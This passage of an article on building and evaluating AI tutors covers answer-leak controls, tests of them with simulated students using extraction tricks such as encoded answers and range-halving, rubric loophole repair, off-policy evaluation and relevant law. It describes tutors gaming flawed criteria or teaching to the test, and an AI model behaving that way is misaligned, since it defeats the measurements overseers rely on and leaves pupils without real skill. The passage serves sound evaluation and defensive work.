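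Recognising a leak is much harder. Kadir wrote two sets of 200 examples, half of them leaks, and revised the checker's rules to fit the first set. The second set contained answers in encoded forms.

| | Leaks caught | Safe replies allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Checker, first set | 100% | 100% |
| Checker, second set | 0% | 97% |
| Verifier, first set | 100% | 83% |
| Verifier, second set | 83% | 96% |

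The checker's perfect score on the first set did not predict how well it would handle new tricks. The verifier did much better on new tricks but still missed 17 leaks in 100.

Kadir then ran 480 conversations in which a simulated student used one of 12 tricks to extract the answer. At least two of three judging models detected a leak in 42 conversations without the control and in eight with it. Six of those eight conversations involved the same problem, and four used a trick that repeatedly halves the range of possible answers. Students got a standard reply in 336 of 800 turns, and the average helpfulness rating fell by 0.19 on a scale from 1 to 2.

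The true number of leaks is probably much higher than eight. Three people rated a sample of the same kind of conversations and, by majority vote, found leaks in 27% of those without the control and 13% of those with it. The panel of models caught only about a tenth of the leaks these raters identified. The raters often disagreed, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that the control roughly halved leakage rather than nearly eliminating it.

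A designer should also try simpler remedies first. On a separate set of 599 prompts, the panel's majority flagged 181 replies from a Gemini 3.5 tutor. Adding the checker and verifier cut this to 14, but helpfulness fell from 1.92 to 1.38. A Gemini 2.5 tutor with its own tutoring prompt, no reference solution and no controls had 19 flagged replies and a helpfulness score of 1.90. Changing the model and the prompt therefore achieved nearly the same reduction with almost no loss of helpfulness, though the judges were Gemini models, which may have affected the results.

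### Better judges and better criteria

Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 10% of leaks independently, a majority vote misses 2.8%. If they all miss the same leaks, it still misses 10%. Kadir's three judges came from one company, yet they disagreed widely, flagging 275, 41 and 16 of the same 480 uncontrolled conversations. A vote among judges with such different standards mostly reflects the middle one. When he and colleagues had two other models re-score 100 of their cases, the ranking of tutors stayed stable. This is reassuring about the choice of judge, but it can't reveal a preference that all the models share.

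The criteria may be flawed, so Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Rubric Armor* that designers look for loopholes before training starts. One language model writes a bad answer intended to get full marks under the current criteria. If it gets full marks and an independent judge confirms that it has a serious flaw, another model revises the criteria. The program keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria are intact. It then tests the new version in the same way, for up to seven rounds. In one example, the criteria for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer was Paris, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks.

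The same method could work on a tutor's criteria. They might require that a reply end with a question and not state the answer. For 2x + 3 = 11, the reply "Subtract 3, then halve the 8. What do you get?" meets both criteria but leaves the pupil almost nothing to do. A useful repair would be to also require that the reply let the pupil choose the next operation.

Yang and colleagues tested the criteria on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. Criteria that a model wrote in one attempt picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the strongest competing method and 77.1% for the repaired criteria. The last figure fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out bad answers. Three small language models trained on the repaired criteria had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. None of this work involved tutoring,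 and the repaired criteria still ranked about 23% of pairs wrongly, which leaves many errors for a tutor to exploit. Repairing the criteria also doesn't show whether the behaviour they describe leads to lasting skill.

Rotating criteria within a fixed pool during training has limited effect. If the reward is the share of criteria a reply meets, and the program draws a random half of the pool each time, the average reward is the same as with the whole pool, so the same tutor is still best. Rotation is more useful if the designer keeps some criteria out of training and watches whether scores on them fall, or regularly writes new ones.

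Varied simulated learners protect against a tutor that suits only one kind of student. A study by He and colleagues drew its trainees from 300 generated profiles with different skill levels and learning styles. But a language model wrote all 300, so a tutor can still exploit whatever they have in common. Including some learners who guess or keep demanding the answer would help, and Kadir's 12 tricks are a good start.

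### Testing a policy on several learner models

Before anyone uses a trained tutor, the designer can predict its results in simulation. The method in *Robust Evaluation Matrix* sets out the predictions in a table, with a row for each policy and a column for each learner model. Here is an invented example, with predicted scores on a 16-point test:

| | Knowledge tracing | Model with forgetting | Model in which skills build on each other |
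|---|---|---|---|
| Existing course | 8.0 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Policy A | 11.0 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Policy B | 9.0 | 8.6 | 8.9 |

A designer who used only knowledge tracing would choose policy A, which the other two models predict to be worse than the existing course. Policy B has a smaller predicted advantage, but all three models predict one.

The method can't detect a mistake that all the models share. The fractions tutor described earlier passed this test but showed no significant benefit in its trial, largely because every model was wrong about how long problems would take. Adding more models wouldn't have helped unless one of them had modelled time differently. The children in the trial also differed from those in the earlier data. In a reanalysis after the trial, the predicted benefit was much smaller for pupils from one school district.

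The learner model that best predicts behaviour may not produce the best teaching policy. Mandel and colleagues fitted models of their puzzle-game players with between 5 and 20 hidden states. The larger models predicted new players' behaviour better, but the best policy came from the model with 10 states. The extra states captured details of play that didn't matter for choosing the next concept.

### Estimating results from old records

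Importance sampling avoids learner models. It reuses lessons taught by an old policy and gives more weight to those in which the old policy happened to do what the new one would have done:

estimated value = (1/n) × Σ wᵢGᵢ, where wᵢ = Π π_new(a | h) / π_old(a | h)

Here n is the number of recorded lessons and Gᵢ is the total reward in lesson i. The weight wᵢ is the product of one ratio for each choice in the lesson. Each ratio is the new policy's probability of taking the action a, given the history h, divided by the old policy's probability of taking it.

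Suppose the old tutor chose between a hint and a question at random, with equal probability, while the new tutor's choices involve no randomness. The weight doubles each time the old tutor's choice matches the one the new tutor would make, and a single mismatch reduces it to zero.

| Choices per lesson | Share of old lessons that match | Weight of a match | Expected matches in 10,000 lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
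| 6 | 1 in 64 | 64 | 156 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 30 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 1.07 billion | 0.00001 |

The variance of the weight is 2^H − 1 for a lesson with H choices, so it roughly doubles with each extra choice. The estimate is still correct on average, but this is of little use with 30 choices, because nearly every set of 10,000 records would give an estimate of zero and about one set in 107,000 would give an estimate about 107,000 times too high.

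Mandel and colleagues could use the method because their game had only six choices. They reduced the variance by weighting each reward only by the choices made before it, since later choices can't affect it. They also split the records into blocks of consecutive days, trained on some blocks and tested on others, so that one unusual school holiday couldn't make a policy look good. The method suits single decisions even better. Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) used data from a million students to assess 43,000 forms of help that a tutor could give after a wrong answer, and found trade-offs between policies optimised for different goals.

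Importance sampling can be right on average and still be unsafe for choosing between policies. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill give an example in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, where a short-sighted policy collects small rewards at once and a better one waits for much larger rewards. With 1,000 records, importance sampling ranked the short-sighted policy first about 60% of the time. A common variant, which divides by the sum of the weights to reduce variance, did so about 95% of the time.

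In another example from Doroudi and colleagues, half the episodes last two steps and half last 80. One policy does well in the short episodes and is worth 1.4 points on average, while the other does well in the long ones and is worth 39.6. The method typically estimated their values at 0.98 and 0.01, because the long episodes almost never matched closely enough to receive much weight. Doroudi and colleagues point out that a student who dislikes a policy may leave early, which produces the short records that this method gives more weight. A designer who relies on it could therefore choose the tutor that makes students leave.

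Other methods of estimating a new tutor's performance from old records also become unreliable when the new tutor does things the old one rarely did. In Bora's course project, the estimate became more inflated as the policy chose its top-ranked actions more consistently, but there was no inflation for an equally consistent policy that stayed close to the recorded teaching.

A tutor that improves results on average can still harm weak students while helping strong ones. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design*, argue that existing methods often overlook differences between students, and address how to choose a policy for each new participant.

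### Trials with people

Simulations and old records can rule out bad tutors, but showing that a tutor works requires a randomised trial. The trial should compare the tutor with the best ordinary method available, because a school has little reason to adopt a tutor that has only been shown to beat a random order of problems. For vocabulary, that method might be a Leitner system, in which flashcards come up less often as the learner gets them right. For algebra, it might be a fixed course with mixed review and worked examples that leave more steps to the student over time.

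The main outcome should be an unassisted test some months later, including some types of question that neither group practised. The results must never enter the reward, or the tutor will start teaching to that test too. Designers can also fit the tutor to the test by picking the best-scoring of many versions, which favours versions that scored well by luck. The final trial therefore needs new questions, and learners whose results weren't used to choose the version. A delayed test still can't detect harm to something it doesn't measure, such as a pupil's interest in the subject.

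The designer should compare everyone assigned to each group, including people who left, and report results by starting level. When some scores are missing, the designer can calculate how much they could change the average. If 90% of learners take a 100-point test and average 65, the whole group's average lies between 58.5 (if everyone missing would have scored 0) and 68.5 (if they would all have scored 100). A 3-point advantage over another group is weak evidence when the average is that uncertain.

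A trial also needs rules for stopping early, written before it starts. Someone who checks the results five times at the usual 5% level, and stops at the first significant difference, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. It may be worth accepting more false alarms about harm than about benefit. But the rules must not depend on practice scores, because good teaching can lower them. Short unassisted quizzes a week or so after each unit are a safer basis, with a margin wide enough that a slow start doesn't end the trial.

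Individual lessons need a stopping rule too. A tutor that continues until mastery may drill a pupil on a skill they can't yet learn. A better rule is to stop when further practice no longer changes the pupil's predicted performance much, which happens both when pupils have mastered the skill and when they are stuck. The program can then tell a teacher which pupils are stuck.

Teachers can catch problems that no designer anticipated, but only if the system shows them the relevant information. In a 45-minute lesson, thirty pupils with thirty tutor decisions each produce 900 decisions, or one every three seconds, so a useful display would pick out pupils who are stuck, guessing or getting unusual amounts of help, and show why the tutor chose its last action. Kadir's system keeps a similar record, which includes the draft reply, the reason for rejecting it and what the student finally saw.

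*Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* notes that few studies have tested ways of dividing the work between teacher and program in real classrooms. It examines an arrangement in which human tutors approach lower-performing students without waiting to be asked. Letting teachers override the program can make teaching worse, because a teacher who sees errors during spaced practice may reasonably conclude that the program is failing. The designer should record overrides and check later whether those pupils did better, taking into account that teachers will mostly step in for pupils who are already struggling.

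### A plan for an algebra tutor

Suppose a school wants a tutor that teaches linear equations to pupils aged 12 and 13 over twelve weeks. A reasonable plan might look like this:

| Stage | What the designer does | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Lets the tutor choose among worked examples, partly worked examples, problems and reviews, with full solutions only after two attempts. Rewards unassisted quiz scores a week after each unit, compared with the prediction from a pre-test | Teachers agree that the limits make sense |
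| Simulation | Compares the tutor with the ordinary course on five learner models, including one that forgets and one that guesses | Better on at least four, and not much worse on any |
| Pilot | Runs it for two weeks with 20 pupils and a teacher watching | No wrong mathematics, and no pupil stuck without the teacher knowing |
| Trial | Randomly assigns 500 pupils within their classes to the tutor or to a fixed course with fading examples and mixed review | No pause under the stopping rule |
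| Final test | Tests everyone unassisted three months after the course, with half the questions on unfamiliar word problems | Higher average, and no sign of harm to the weakest third |
| Wider use | Keeps one class in twenty on the fixed course and writes a new test every year | Tutor's pupils stay ahead |

The trial pauses if the tutor's pupils fall 0.2 standard deviations behind the comparison group on the unassisted quizzes, or if the share who stop attending is 5 percentage points higher. The exact thresholds are judgement calls, but the designer should settle them before seeing any results. With 250 pupils per group, the trial can reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations on the final test if the pre-test correlates 0.7 with it and at least 200 pupils in each group take it. The trial is too small to rule out a modest harm to the weakest third, which is one reason to keep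 a comparison group after the tutor goes into wider use.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, many tutors of this kind will count as high-risk under the AI Act. Annex III lists AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes in educational and vocational institutions, including systems that use the outcomes to steer a student's learning. It also lists systems that assess what level of education someone should receive. A tutor that quizzes pupils in a school and uses the results to choose their next lesson fits the first description closely, but an app that an adult uses outside any institution may not fit either. Article 6 exempts some systems with narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, as a tutor that keeps an estimate of each pupil's knowledge probably does.

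Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks to people under 18, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. Article 14 requires that people can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn in use to reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back into later training. This applies directly to a tutor that learns from pupils it has already taught badly. These duties do not require the provider to show that pupils remember more a year later.

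The rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems, including those in education, don't apply yet. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026) moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). General-purpose chatbots may also fall under the rules. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes draft guidance under which the provider of a multi-purpose system would have to meet the high-risk duties unless it consistently excluded high-risk uses in its documentation, marketing and contracts.

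Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data. A school's AI tutor therefore can't earn reward for signs of interest in a pupil's face, voice or typing rhythm. Under the guidelines, the ban doesn't cover inferring from the words of a message that a pupil seems frustrated.

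The main US federal rule on young children's data is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule. An online service must get verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information from children under 13 if it is aimed at them or its operator knows they use it. The algebra tutor would need this consent for its 12-year-olds but not for its 13-year-olds, though state laws may add duties for both. Under guidance from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the rule, a school can consent in the parents' place if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes.

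The Commission amended the rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. They now need separate parental consent to disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The Commission has said that disclosing data to train AI is not integral. Companies must also have a written retention policy, keep the data only as long as its stated purpose reasonably requires, and never keep it indefinitely. A designer who wants to test pupils a year after the course therefore has to include that follow-up in the stated purpose from the start, or the company may have to delete the records before the most informative test.
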